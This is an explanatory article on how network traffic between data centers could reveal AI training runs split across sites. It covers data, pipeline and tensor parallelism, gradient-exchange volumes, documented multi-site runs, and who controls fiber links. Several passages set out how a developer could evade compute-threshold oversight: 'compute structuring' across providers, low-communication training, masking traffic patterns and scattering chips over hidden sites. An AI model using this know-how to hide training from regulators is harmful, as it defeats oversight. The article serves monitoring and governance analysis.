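# Inter-site network traffic as evidence of AI training split across data centers

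## Training one model in several data centers, and why an overseer would watch the links

Inter-site network traffic is the data that passes between data centers over optical fiber. A developer can train one AI model on chips in two or more data centers at once, and the sites in such a multi-site run have to exchange data throughout the training. An overseer (a regulator, a treaty body, another state or an auditor) might use this traffic as evidence of whether a developer keeps to limits on training. The overseer could look at how much data moves between sites, when, and in which direction, without reading any of it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that such monitoring might reveal a training run divided among several cloud providers, though they expect it to be difficult.

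### What a training step sends

The models behind today's chatbots consist of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, compare its outputs with the right ones, and compute how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This list of corrections, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter, so it is as long as the parameter list. The chips then adjust every parameter slightly in the direction the gradient gives, and the next step starts with a new batch.

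No single chip can do this for a large model in a useful time, so engineers divide the work. The simplest way to do it, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains, is to divide the batch. Each group of chips holds a replica, a full working copy of the model, and computes a gradient from its own share of the examples. If replica *i* handles *b<sub>i</sub>* examples and their average gradient is *g<sub>i</sub>*, the replicas combine their results into

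*g* = (*b*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b<sub>n</sub>g<sub>n</sub>*) / (*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b<sub>n</sub>*)

and each of them applies the same *g* to the same parameters. This is data parallelism. The exchange that puts the replicas back in agreement is synchronization, and the usual operation for it is an all-reduce, which averages data across machines and gives every machine the answer. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, point out that the replicas need not be equal in size: a campus with 75,000 chips can take a batch three quarters as large as a campus with 100,000, and the weighted average takes care of the difference.

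Apart from rounding, *g* is the gradient that one machine would have computed from the whole batch, so an overseer can't tell from the finished parameters how many sites took part. The overseer has to detect the split during the run or find it in records.

Engineers can also divide the model itself. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips, which pass intermediate results forward and corrections back.

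| Method | What the chips divide | What they send | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | the batch of examples | gradients, about as long as the parameter list | once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | the layers of the model | intermediate results at the boundary between groups of layers | several times per step, in both directions |
| Tensor parallelism | the arithmetic inside each layer | partial results of that arithmetic | several times per layer, in every step |

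Large runs use all of these together. Distance slows tensor parallelism most, because the chips would wait on the fiber in every layer. It slows data parallelism least, because the chips exchange data only once per step and can compute during part of that exchange. Even so, standard training runs in lockstep. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a delay at any point leaves the remaining chips idle until the last results arrive. This is why developers have long packed their chips into one building.

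### Why developers split runs anyway

Developers split training across data centers mostly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing trends, reports that the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five gigawatts would take some work. Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Local opposition is another obstacle. *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026), an opinion piece in Observer, counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

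Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run to test whether splitting would work at the largest scale. The design places a data center beside each of 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would take at most 5% longer than the same run on one campus, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of constructing the data centers.

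Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses when they can get them. Long links add points of failure, interstate fiber needs permits, and a cluster spread across distant sites would be poorly suited to any future training method that requires more communication. On this view, developers will expand single sites toward about a gigawatt and spread a run widely only when it outgrows them, at 10 gigawatts and beyond. If so, the very largest runs are the most likely to span distant sites for innocent reasons, and a developer would have no such obvious reason to spread a smaller run over many sites.

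### The documented cases

Google has confirmed the practice most plainly. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on Google's first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Ultra, on Google's own TPU chips in multiple data centers. The chips were grouped into "superpods" of 4,096. The team split the model across the chips in each superpod, used data parallelism between superpods, and kept the whole run synchronous. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with pods of 8,960 chips.

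Neither report names the sites or the distances between them. Epoch AI's description of the buildings as "nearby" is its own reasonable guess. Patel and colleagues found three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away, and reported that Google's software could spread a synchronous training run across several campuses in one region. They did not show that any Gemini model was trained on those campuses.

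The evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers is weaker than the model's reputation suggests. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a company video that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the team had to turn to "multicluster training" (transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website). But a cluster is not the same as a data center, and two clusters can be on one campus, so his remark does not settle whether the training was split across data centers. Kryś and colleagues, who may well be right, list GPT-4.5 among the models that developers trained across several data centers, and add that the distances between the sites are not public.

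For Microsoft, by contrast, there is a great deal of public detail about the network and very little about what runs on it. In late 2025 the company opened a data center near Atlanta, the second of a design it calls Fairwater, and linked it to the first, in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two roughly 700 miles apart. The link is part of an AI wide-area network, or AI WAN, for which Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber. In Microsoft's announcement, Alistair Speirs, a manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". However, the announcement names no model that trained in both states, and Russinovich says in it that nobody had really run into the need to train across regions yet. A companion post, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), says the network also serves to allocate varied AI workloads among sites so that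 no chips stand idle. Half a year later, OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI trains frontier models on Fairwater supercomputers, but it describes the network inside a supercomputer and mentions no run that spans two sites. Microsoft has clearly built the means for a training run across sites 700 miles apart, but the public record does not show whether anyone has carried one out there.

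NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs in one data center as a baseline, then on about the same number split between two data centers some 1,000 kilometers apart. The split run kept over 96% of the baseline speed. NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software and used far fewer chips than a frontier run does, but the result shows that synchronization over such distances is not impractical in principle.

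When data centers are close together, it is hard to say what counts as one site. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which is planned to draw about a gigawatt, joins the separate networks of several buildings into one. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that Meta has already used the first stage to train its Muse models. An overseer watching only long-haul fiber would miss a training run split between neighbouring buildings. A fast link is also not enough to make two clusters work as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* lists propagation delay, congestion and packet loss among the reasons, and describes equipment for training across regions as only just arriving.

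### What a split does to rules based on compute

Several governments have written, or considered, rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the total is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. These rules rely on the assumption that a training run big enough to matter needs a big cluster, and that big clusters are few and easy to find. The assumption holds up well for single sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, a directory entry from July 2026, estimates that the site has 636 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of about 769,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Epoch AI, an outsider, made the estimate without the operator's help, using satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures.

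When a training run is split across data centers, an overseer can't infer the model's total training compute from the compute used at one site. Suppose a rule applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and two data centers each perform 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training over one winter. If they train two separate models, neither falls under the rule. If they train one model together, its total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the rule applies. The buildings, chips and electricity bills are the same in both cases, but the traffic between the sites differs. Kryś and colleagues call it "compute structuring" when a developer deliberately divides a run into smaller parallel workloads at different cloud providers so that none of them draws attention. Because each provider sees only its own part, Kryś and colleagues think detection would be hard unless providers share information.

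### The argument for watching traffic

The case for treating inter-site traffic as evidence of a multi-site run rests on four premises:

1. The sites of one run must exchange data.
2. That exchange differs from other traffic in volume or pattern.
3. Someone other than the operator, the company or state that runs the data centers, can observe it.
4. The operator cannot cheaply shrink or reshape it.

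The argument needs all four. If any one of them is false, it fails, however secure the other three may be.

The safest of these premises is that the sites must exchange data. Replicas that start out identical but never communicate will diverge because they learn from different examples, and the developer ends up with two models. The premise leaves open how often the sites communicate. Patel and colleagues describe a method from Meta, Branch-Train-Merge, in which copies of a model train separately on different data and the developer merges them afterwards. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had solved the merging for large modern models. If it had worked, a training run could have needed very little traffic between sites.

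It is more doubtful that the exchange looks different from other traffic. Ordinary synchronous training produces a recognisable pattern, in which the replicas compute, send all their gradients in a burst, and compute again. But the links between AI data centers also carry other heavy traffic, and Microsoft designed its network to carry many kinds of work. Training is also changing. Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a very large run would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. One site can generate the attempts while another trains the model on them, and the traffic between the two need not follow the pattern of gradient exchange.

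Whether an outsider can observe the traffic depends on who owns the fiber. Microsoft's AI WAN runs over dedicated fiber, some of it new and some bought years ago and repurposed, so there may be no outside carrier that an overseer could ask about the traffic.

The argument holds if an operator can't reduce the traffic without much slower training, a much weaker model or a lot of extra engineering, which is what "cheaply" means in the last premise. Yet low-communication methods, in which replicas train alone for long stretches, can already cut traffic between sites by a factor of about 500, and Kryś and colleagues think that ways of masking the pattern probably exist too. Honest developers also have reason to use low-communication methods, because they save bandwidth, so the signal could fade even if no one is trying to hide anything.

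### Known sites and hidden sites

How strong the premises need to be depends on what the overseer knows at the start. In one case, there are a few large sites whose location, owner and rough chip count are public, like the Fairwater pair, and the overseer wants to find out whether they are working on one run. The overseer knows which endpoints to watch and can compare the traffic with what the known number of chips would need to send. In the other case, there may be many small, unlisted sites in rented halls or ordinary office buildings, and the overseer wants to find out whether they exist. The overseer has no endpoints to start from and would have to pick out a run from everybody's traffic. A pattern that would be quite persuasive between two known campuses could be worthless for this search, because so many connections unrelated to training would resemble it.

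Kryś and colleagues make a related distinction between distributed training, in which one central entity coordinates physically distant pools of compute, and decentralised training, in which a community contributes the compute without central coordination. Other authors use the terms loosely. Epoch AI describes its 23-site plan as "decentralized" in the title, although the plan is distributed by this definition. An overseer's difficulty, however, depends on what is visible rather than on who is in charge. If a company secretly spread a run over forty rented halls, the run would count as distributed training but would be as hard to find as one by any community of volunteers.

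Volunteers have already contributed hardware to this kind of training. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents, and in March 2026 the Templar project trained one with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using hardware from more than 70 contributors. Observer reports that Templar's model came close on benchmarks to Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023. Both projects publicized their work, so they show that scattered training works but provide little evidence about whether it can stay hidden. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that this kind of training is growing about twentyfold a year but considers it unlikely that its developers will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise expects governments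 to be able to keep track of who trains frontier models, though it cautions that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. For frontier models, then, the known sites look like the more pressing problem for now. Neither forecast offers much reassurance about a state or rich company that quietly buys chips and deliberately spreads them across sites, since it would not depend on volunteers for compute.

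## How much data a multi-site run sends, and when

In ordinary synchronous training, the sites of a multi-site run exchange gradients at every step. The amount of data they must send depends on the size of the model and the number of sites, and the speed at which they must send it depends on how long a step takes.

### The volume of one exchange

Let *P* be the number of parameters and *b* the number of bytes that each entry of the gradient takes up. The gradient then has the size *S* = *P* × *b*. Suppose *N* sites have each computed a gradient and all of them need the sum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, find the minimum traffic by following a single entry. The machines pass partial sums along, each adding its own value, so at least *N* − 1 messages must go out before any machine can have the complete sum. The other *N* − 1 machines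 then need at least one more message each to learn the result. That makes 2(*N* − 1) messages per entry. If the sites share the work equally, each of them sends

*V* = 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*

per step and receives the same amount. For two sites, *V* is simply *S*. As the number of sites grows, *V* approaches 2*S* but never reaches it.

A standard all-reduce achieves this minimum in two stages. In the first, each site is assigned an equal share of the gradient's entries, receives the other sites' values for that share, and adds them to its own. In the second, it sends the sums to the other sites. With two sites, each sends half a gradient in each stage. Some developers update the parameters between the stages and send the new parameters instead of the summed gradients, which leaves the volume unchanged if both use the same number of bytes.

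The load on a link depends on the layout. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the sites form a ring, and each link between neighbours carries 22/23 of a gradient in each direction per step. If 22 sites sent their gradients to one hub instead, each would send only one gradient per step, but the hub would send 22. An overseer who can watch only one link must know or guess how the operator arranged the exchange.

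*N* counts sites rather than chips because the chips at each site can add up their gradients before sending anything to other sites. NVIDIA describes this procedure, hierarchical all-reduce, in three steps. The chips in each data center sum their gradients so that each chip ends up with the total for one slice. Each chip then combines its slice with the matching slices from the other data centers. Finally, the chips in each data center share the results with each other. If a site ran 100 replicas, local summing would cut the traffic over the fiber from 100 gradients per step to one. Adding chips to a site therefore doesn't make each exchange bigger, although it may shorten the steps and make exchanges more frequent.

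The results of a small experiment match the formula. For *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Camilli trained a very small language model in two and then four software containers on a single server and recorded the packets sent between them. The payload was proportional to the number of bits per entry, and the total communication grew linearly with the number of participants, as 2(*N* − 1)*S* predicts. Because everything ran on one machine, the experiment did not test how long links behave.

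### A model with a trillion parameters

If two sites train a model with one trillion parameters and use two bytes per gradient entry, the full gradient is 2 terabytes (TB), or 2 trillion bytes. Each site sends that much per step, which is 16 trillion bits. With 10-second steps, traffic averages 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction, or about 17,000 TB per day each way.

| Change to the example | Each site sends per step | Average sending rate of each site |
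| --- | --- | --- |
| none (2 sites, 2 bytes, 10-second step) | 2 TB | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| 5-second step | 2 TB | 3.2 Tbit/s |
| 30-second step | 2 TB | 0.53 Tbit/s |
| 1 byte per entry | 1 TB | 0.8 Tbit/s |
| 4 bytes per entry | 4 TB | 3.2 Tbit/s |
| 4 sites | 3 TB | 2.4 Tbit/s |
| 23 sites | 3.8 TB | 3.1 Tbit/s |

Two bytes is a reasonable middle value. Epoch AI assumes it for gradients even when the chips do most of their arithmetic with one-byte numbers.

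The operator has more freedom to change the step time. Chips often process a batch in several portions and add up the gradients as they go. They synchronize only once per parameter update (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), so a larger batch means fewer exchanges for the same amount of training data. But beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the more precise gradient from a larger batch is hardly worth the extra computation.

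Batch size is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million tokens for its v3 model. With batches of that size, the example run would process about 54 trillion tokens in 100 days. Epoch AI uses an estimate that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the training data, reaching 1.1 billion tokens for 2,000 trillion tokens of data. By the same rule, the example run could use batches of about 180 million tokens. The same chips would then take nearly 30 seconds per step, and the average traffic rate would fall to a little over 0.5 Tbit/s. This is a rough extrapolation, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue on theoretical grounds that the critical batch size grows more slowly, with the sixth root of the training compute. Still, it suggests that larger batches can cut the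 traffic only about threefold before they start to waste computing power.

An overseer who knew the bytes per entry and could time the steps could work out the parameter count from the traffic, but estimating training compute from that count is much harder. A training step takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token if every token passes through the whole model. With 63 million tokens per step, the example run would reach about 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. But many current models are sparse, meaning they send each token through only a small part of their parameters. The same run would use only 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the model used one parameter in 18 for each token, a ratio Epoch AI takes from DeepSeek v3. A batch of millions of tokens would still use all the parameters, so the gradient would be just as long and the sites would still exchange 2 TB per step. The two runs could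 therefore produce identical traffic, even though a rule with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cover only the first.

However, at 30% of the H100's peak speed for one-byte arithmetic, the dense model would need about 63,000 H100s to finish a step in 10 seconds, while the sparse one would need about 3,500. An overseer who already has a rough chip count for known sites can therefore use it alongside the traffic. The chip count limits how much compute the sites could supply, and the traffic can suggest whether they are working together, but neither is enough alone.

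Under the formula, a small hidden site's traffic does not shrink with its share of the chips. If a company spread the example run over forty rented halls, each hall would hold only a fortieth of the hardware but would still have to send 3.9 TB per step, or 3.1 Tbit/s. A single exchange would take 52 minutes on the 10-gigabit office connection that Epoch AI uses for comparison, and six days at about 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical consumer upload speed. A scattered run therefore needs either very large fiber links at every site or methods that synchronize rarely and compress what they send.

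### Splitting the layers between sites

This assumes data parallelism between the sites. An operator could instead use pipeline parallelism, with the first half of the model's layers at one site and the second half at the other. All copies of a given layer would then be at the same site, so intermediate results would cross the fiber instead of parameter gradients.

For each token, the site with the early layers sends forward a list of numbers as long as the model is wide, and later receives an equally long list of corrections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the width of large language models at around 10,000. With 63 million tokens per step and two bytes per number, this comes to about 1.3 TB each way, or 1 Tbit/s for a 10-second step. Doubling the width raises the total to 2.5 TB each way, more than the 2 TB of gradients in the original example. Which split sends less depends on the model's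 design and the batch size.

Larger batches do not lower the average rate here, because every token still has to cross the boundary. The rate depends on how many tokens the sites process per second, not on how often they update the parameters. The timing also differs, because the operator keeps both sites busy by cutting the batch into many small pieces and sending each one across as soon as it is ready. An overseer looking for one large exchange per step could miss such a run, even though the average rate would be similar.

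Engineers disagree about which method suits long distances better. *CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues write in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) that production systems commonly put data-parallel replicas at different sites. NVIDIA recommends both methods, so an overseer would have to be ready for either.

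Tensor parallelism, by contrast, has to stay within one site. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, cite an estimate that the first step of training a 3-billion-parameter model on 32 machines produces 85 gigabytes (GB) of tensor-parallel traffic, 1 GB of pipeline traffic and 0.74 GB of data-parallel traffic. Huawei engineers wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It expired in October 2025 and was never a standard, but it is one of the few attempts to describe AI traffic between data centers in general terms. According to the draft, data parallelism can tolerate delays of several hundred milliseconds and a pipeline tens of milliseconds, but tensor parallelism can tolerate only tens of microseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of fiber,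 so tensor parallelism can span a few kilometers at most.

### Bursts, symmetry and stops

Fressancourt and colleagues describe the traffic of synchronized training as an "on-off" pattern, in which a small number of very large flows start and stop almost together. The pattern is sharper on wide-area links with more spare capacity. In the trillion-parameter example, a 1.6 Tbit/s link would need the whole 10 seconds to carry the gradient, so it would always be busy, and the sites would have to compute and send at the same time to keep up. A 16 Tbit/s link would carry the gradient in one second and then be idle until the next exchange. Epoch AI's 23-site design is an extreme case, with a hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model and links that can carry 6,000 Tbit/s. Each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second in a step of about 5 seconds, so the links would be idle more than 95%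 of the time. The operator would pay for this extra capacity so that the chips rarely have to wait.

Developers have good reason to smooth the bursts even if they don't want to hide them. The backward pass, in which the chips compute the gradient, starts with the model's last layer and works towards the first, so the chips can send the last layer's gradient while they compute the others. NVIDIA's software splits the transfers into chunks so that it can send them during other work. The backward pass takes about two thirds of the arithmetic in a step. If the chips in the example process the batch in one go, they could spread the 2 TB over almost 7 seconds, at about 2.4 Tbit/s, with a gap of 3 seconds during the forward pass. If they process the batch in portions, the gradient is complete only in the last portion, so they have less time to send it.

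The network also smooths the traffic. Links between sites usually have less capacity than the networks inside each site, and Scazzariello and colleagues cite a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 at Meta. A burst that leaves the chips faster than the long link can carry it has to queue, so it arrives over a longer period and at a lower peak rate.

Overlap and queues change the timing of traffic within a step, but the volume per step stays the same. An overseer would need to measure the traffic several times a second, or at least every second or two, to see the steps. A five-minute average covers 30 steps of the example run and shows only a steady 1.6 Tbit/s. That steady rate may still be informative, since few customers send so much for so long, but other large transfers can produce it too.

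The traffic is also balanced. In an all-reduce between two sites, each site sends as much as it receives in every step, and it sends and receives at nearly the same time. A pipeline split also sends equal volumes both ways over a whole step, but not necessarily at the same time. With a simple schedule, most of the forward traffic comes first and the corrections follow.

Frontier training runs last for months. Epoch AI assumes 100 days, in line with the runs for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3. The volume of data sent per step stays the same as long as the operator keeps the same model and precision, but the interval between exchanges can grow. Developers tend to start with small batches and enlarge them during training, so each step would take longer on a constant number of chips.

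Failures could be the most distinctive part of the pattern. Synchronous training runs in lockstep, so a single failed link may delay the whole system after a few steps, as Fressancourt and colleagues note. Traffic between all the sites would then stop at about the same time, even on working links, and resume together after the repair. A simultaneous stop is hard to explain if the sites are working on unrelated jobs, though a shared power or network fault could also cause one.

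Real traffic will not match the formula exactly, because packets also have headers and some packets are lost and sent again. Scazzariello and colleagues simulated two sites with 32 GPUs each and a delay of 5 milliseconds between them. A 250 MB transfer from one site arrived while the chips at the other were exchanging 4 GB among themselves. The switch ran out of memory and dropped about 91% of the incoming data, and the sender had to resend about 90% of it, so the long link carried nearly twice the useful volume. The researchers chose this collision to show why their remedy is needed, so the result does not show that losses this heavy are typical. Even so, a measured volume above *V* does not rule out a training run.

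### When one site generates and another trains

Reinforcement learning produces quite different traffic. When one site generates the model's answers to training tasks and another trains the model on them, the training site only has to send new parameters to the generating site and receive the answers.

*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses for this kind of training. The machines that generate answers need the new parameters after each training step, typically every few minutes to every few tens of minutes. For the largest models, the parameters total several terabytes, while the prompts and answers are small. Generation can take more than 90% of the training time, so developers look for extra chips to do it, including in other data centers.

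For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, sending an update every 10 minutes averages 27 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a sixtieth of the rate in the synchronous example. In the other direction, a hundred million tokens of answers at four bytes per token take up 0.4 GB, compared with 2 TB for one set of parameters. Even if the generating site adds other data to each token, it will send far less than it receives.

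Ye and colleagues tested their system, TensorHub, between two data centers with a 9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen GPUs in one did the training, and eight in the other ran four copies of the model to generate answers. Each machine had a 200 Gbit/s network card for traffic between the sites. With the older software, every copy fetched the parameters over the long link separately, and each GPU waited 7.8 seconds in a step of 68 seconds. With TensorHub, one copy fetched them in 2.5 seconds and the other three got them from it locally, which cut the step time to 60 seconds. One set of parameters is about 20 GB, so average traffic on the long link would have fallen from roughly 9 Gbit/s to under 3. This was a small test by the system's developers, who tested larger models only within one data center. But the saving does not depend on the size of the model, because a generating site needs only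 one copy of each update, however many chips it has.

A reinforcement learning run split across sites is harder to recognise than a synchronous one, even if the operator hides nothing. Its traffic is much lower, goes mostly one way, and comes in bursts minutes apart. A site may do most of the run's computing while sending almost nothing. An overseer would therefore be wrong to dismiss a link because it carries much more traffic in one direction than the other.

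### Tests over long fiber

Published tests show that long links can carry training traffic, but they provide much less information about how much traffic a real run sends. The closest to a frontier run is NVIDIA's test with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4, split over about 1,000 kilometers between Oracle data centers in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Each site had 1,536 GPUs, and the round-trip delay between them was 21 milliseconds. The chips used 49% of their theoretical computing speed for useful training work, compared with 51% in the baseline run in a single data center. These are the vendor's own figures, and NVIDIA gives neither the capacity of the link nor the number of bytes that crossed it. At two bytes per entry, the formula predicts 680 GB each way per step, but this can't be converted to a rate without the step time.

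Network delay seems to have slowed the run only slightly. If a step takes several seconds, a round trip of 21 milliseconds is well under 1% of it. Over such distances, the link's capacity matters more than its length.

The router manufacturer Juniper tested a shorter distance and did publish data rates. In *Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers*, Shokarev (2025) connected two NVIDIA machines through a 50-kilometer spool of fiber. Each machine used two GPUs, each with a 400 Gbit/s network card, so it could send up to 800 Gbit/s to the other. Shokarev expected an average of about 200 Gbit/s on each of four parallel links. The GPUs repeatedly ran all-reduces on arrays of 4 to 16 GB. With larger buffers and other adjusted settings, they came close to the maximum possible rate of about 390 Gbit/s per card.

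Shokarev's test was a benchmark in which the GPUs did no training between one all-reduce and the next, so its results don't show how traffic would burst in a real run. Under a standard setting that keeps each flow on one link, some of the four links carried much more traffic than others because there were so few flows. When Shokarev let the routers spread individual packets over all four links, the load became even. An overseer who can observe only one of several parallel links can therefore estimate total traffic by multiplying by the number of links if packets are spread this way, but that estimate could be badly wrong if each flow stays on one link.

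The largest capacity figures are for a link used by WhiteFiber, a US company that rents out AI computing. The link joins two clusters of NVIDIA H200 chips over about 83 kilometers of dark fiber, with equipment from the network company DriveNets. DriveNets (2026) announced a capacity of 111.2 Tbit/s with 0.9 milliseconds of delay, and described the link as a live commercial deployment. *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment*, by Haim, a marketing director at DriveNets, gives 136 Tbit/s for the same distance and delay, and does not explain the difference.

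The two figures most likely differ because WhiteFiber had more of the fiber in use when the higher one was measured. Dark fiber carries many channels of light at different wavelengths, and an operator can add more as needed. WhiteFiber (2026) says its 111 Tbit/s comes from research and development testing that used only a portion of the available spectrum. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* adds that the company planned to light the rest. Both figures are also whole multiples of 800 Gbit/s, a common data rate for one channel (139 channels make 111.2 Tbit/s and 170 make 136 Tbit/s). That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the links could also have been counted differently for each figure. Haim specifies that his figure is the total in one direction.

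Either way, these are vendor figures for the link's capacity. DriveNets says it compared performance within one site with performance between the sites, using one rack of GPUs at each end. Haim reports that training across the two sites was nearly as fast as training within one. But even one of NVIDIA's denser 72-GPU racks has network ports for only 28.8 Tbit/s, about a quarter of the lower figure, so a training test between two racks cannot have filled the link.

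The trillion-parameter example would use even less of the link, averaging 1.6 Tbit/s, or 1.4% of its 111.2 Tbit/s capacity. If the chips could use the whole link, each exchange would take about a seventh of a second. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes another large network, dedicated to AI research, that will connect five US data center locations over more than 3,400 kilometers with a total capacity of over 138 Tbit/s. An overseer could learn from such a figure that the sites are able to train a very large model together, but would have to measure the traffic to find out whether they do.

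## Who controls the fiber and the interconnection points, and what each can see

An overseer who wants to measure the traffic between two data centers needs access to equipment that counts it. The routers and switches on every working link already count the bytes that pass through each port, and engineers use those totals to plan capacity and find faults. The fiber itself keeps no count, so what an outsider can learn about a multi-site run depends mainly on who runs the equipment at its ends, which is often a different company from the one that owns the fiber.

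### Seven ways to join two sites

The table gives the typical arrangement for each kind of link, though contracts can change it. The last column lists who could report traffic volume today without installing anything new.

| Link | Who owns the glass | Who owns the transmission equipment | Who can already count bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's own fiber | the operator | the operator | the operator |
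| Leased dark fiber | a carrier or other fiber company | the operator | the operator |
| Leased wavelength (one color of light on a carrier's fiber) | the carrier | the carrier, up to the port where the operator plugs in | the operator, and often the carrier |
| Carrier's Ethernet or internet service | the carrier, plus other networks if the traffic crosses the internet | the same companies | the operator and every network on the path |
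| Private cross-connect (a cable between two customers in one colocation building) | the building's owner | the two customers | the two customers |
| Public internet exchange | the exchange or the building's owner | the exchange for the shared switch, the members for their routers | the exchange and the two members |
| Submarine cable | one company or a consortium | usually whoever holds each fiber pair | whoever runs the equipment on that pair |

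Kannan Raj, an infrastructure architect at Oracle, told a conference panel that links between AI sites can range from 10 kilometers to thousands of kilometers, RCR Wireless reports. Distance affects how many other companies have equipment on the route. For sites less than about 50 kilometers apart, Patel and colleagues describe a design in which the operator plugs transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, directly into its own switches in both buildings. The only other device it may need is a passive component that merges up to 64 colors of light onto one fiber pair, so no other company has powered equipment on the link.

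Longer links need an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers. A 700-mile (1,130-kilometer) route, like the one between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, would need at least eleven. On leased fiber, the fiber company often provides the huts that house the amplifiers. But an amplifier boosts the light without converting it to an electrical signal, so it can't count bytes. Some routes of thousands of kilometers also need regenerators, which do convert the signal, and whoever runs those could in principle read the traffic.

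A carrier that leases out a wavelength runs the transmission equipment. Its ports can often count the data the customer sends, although the carrier doesn't need the count for billing because the price usually doesn't depend on use. The order also shows how much capacity the customer leased. The trillion-parameter example would fill four wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s, so if the sites had ordered only one and had no other connection, an overseer could rule out that run without measuring any traffic.

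Carriers see more when they sell Ethernet or internet service, because their own switches and routers forward the customer's packets. Internet providers commonly bill large customers by measured use, so they also keep records of that use. But they usually bill from five-minute averages, which are too coarse to show training steps.

Most networks meet in colocation buildings, where many companies rent space for network equipment. Equinix (2025), one of the largest owners of such buildings, counts more than 270 interconnection hubs. The building's owner installs the cables between customers, called cross-connects, so it knows which two customers each cable joins, but it has no equipment on the cable. At a public exchange, members send traffic to each other through a shared switch, and the exchange can count what passes through every port. However, an operator has little reason to use an exchange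 for traffic between two of its own sites. Traffic between sites rented from different providers, or between volunteers' machines, might pass through one.

Submarine cables come ashore at a few known landing stations and carry few fibers. Patel and colleagues give 8 to 12 pairs as common, compared with hundreds or thousands on a land route. This makes the cables look convenient to monitor, but the company that runs the landing station may not have access to the traffic counters it houses, because on many newer cables each holder of a fiber pair lights it with its own equipment. Patel and colleagues also expect training across oceans to be much harder than training across land.

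### The largest runs use the least visible links

The more data a run has to send, the more likely the operator is to light the fiber with its own equipment. One fiber pair with standard plug-in transceivers can carry 25.5 Tbit/s over a short distance, about sixteen times what the trillion-parameter example needs. To buy that much capacity as a service, the operator would need 64 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s. According to Patel and colleagues, the large cloud companies prefer to build their own networks and deal directly with equipment makers and construction firms. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also use most of the capacity on the world's international cables and own all or part of many newer ones.

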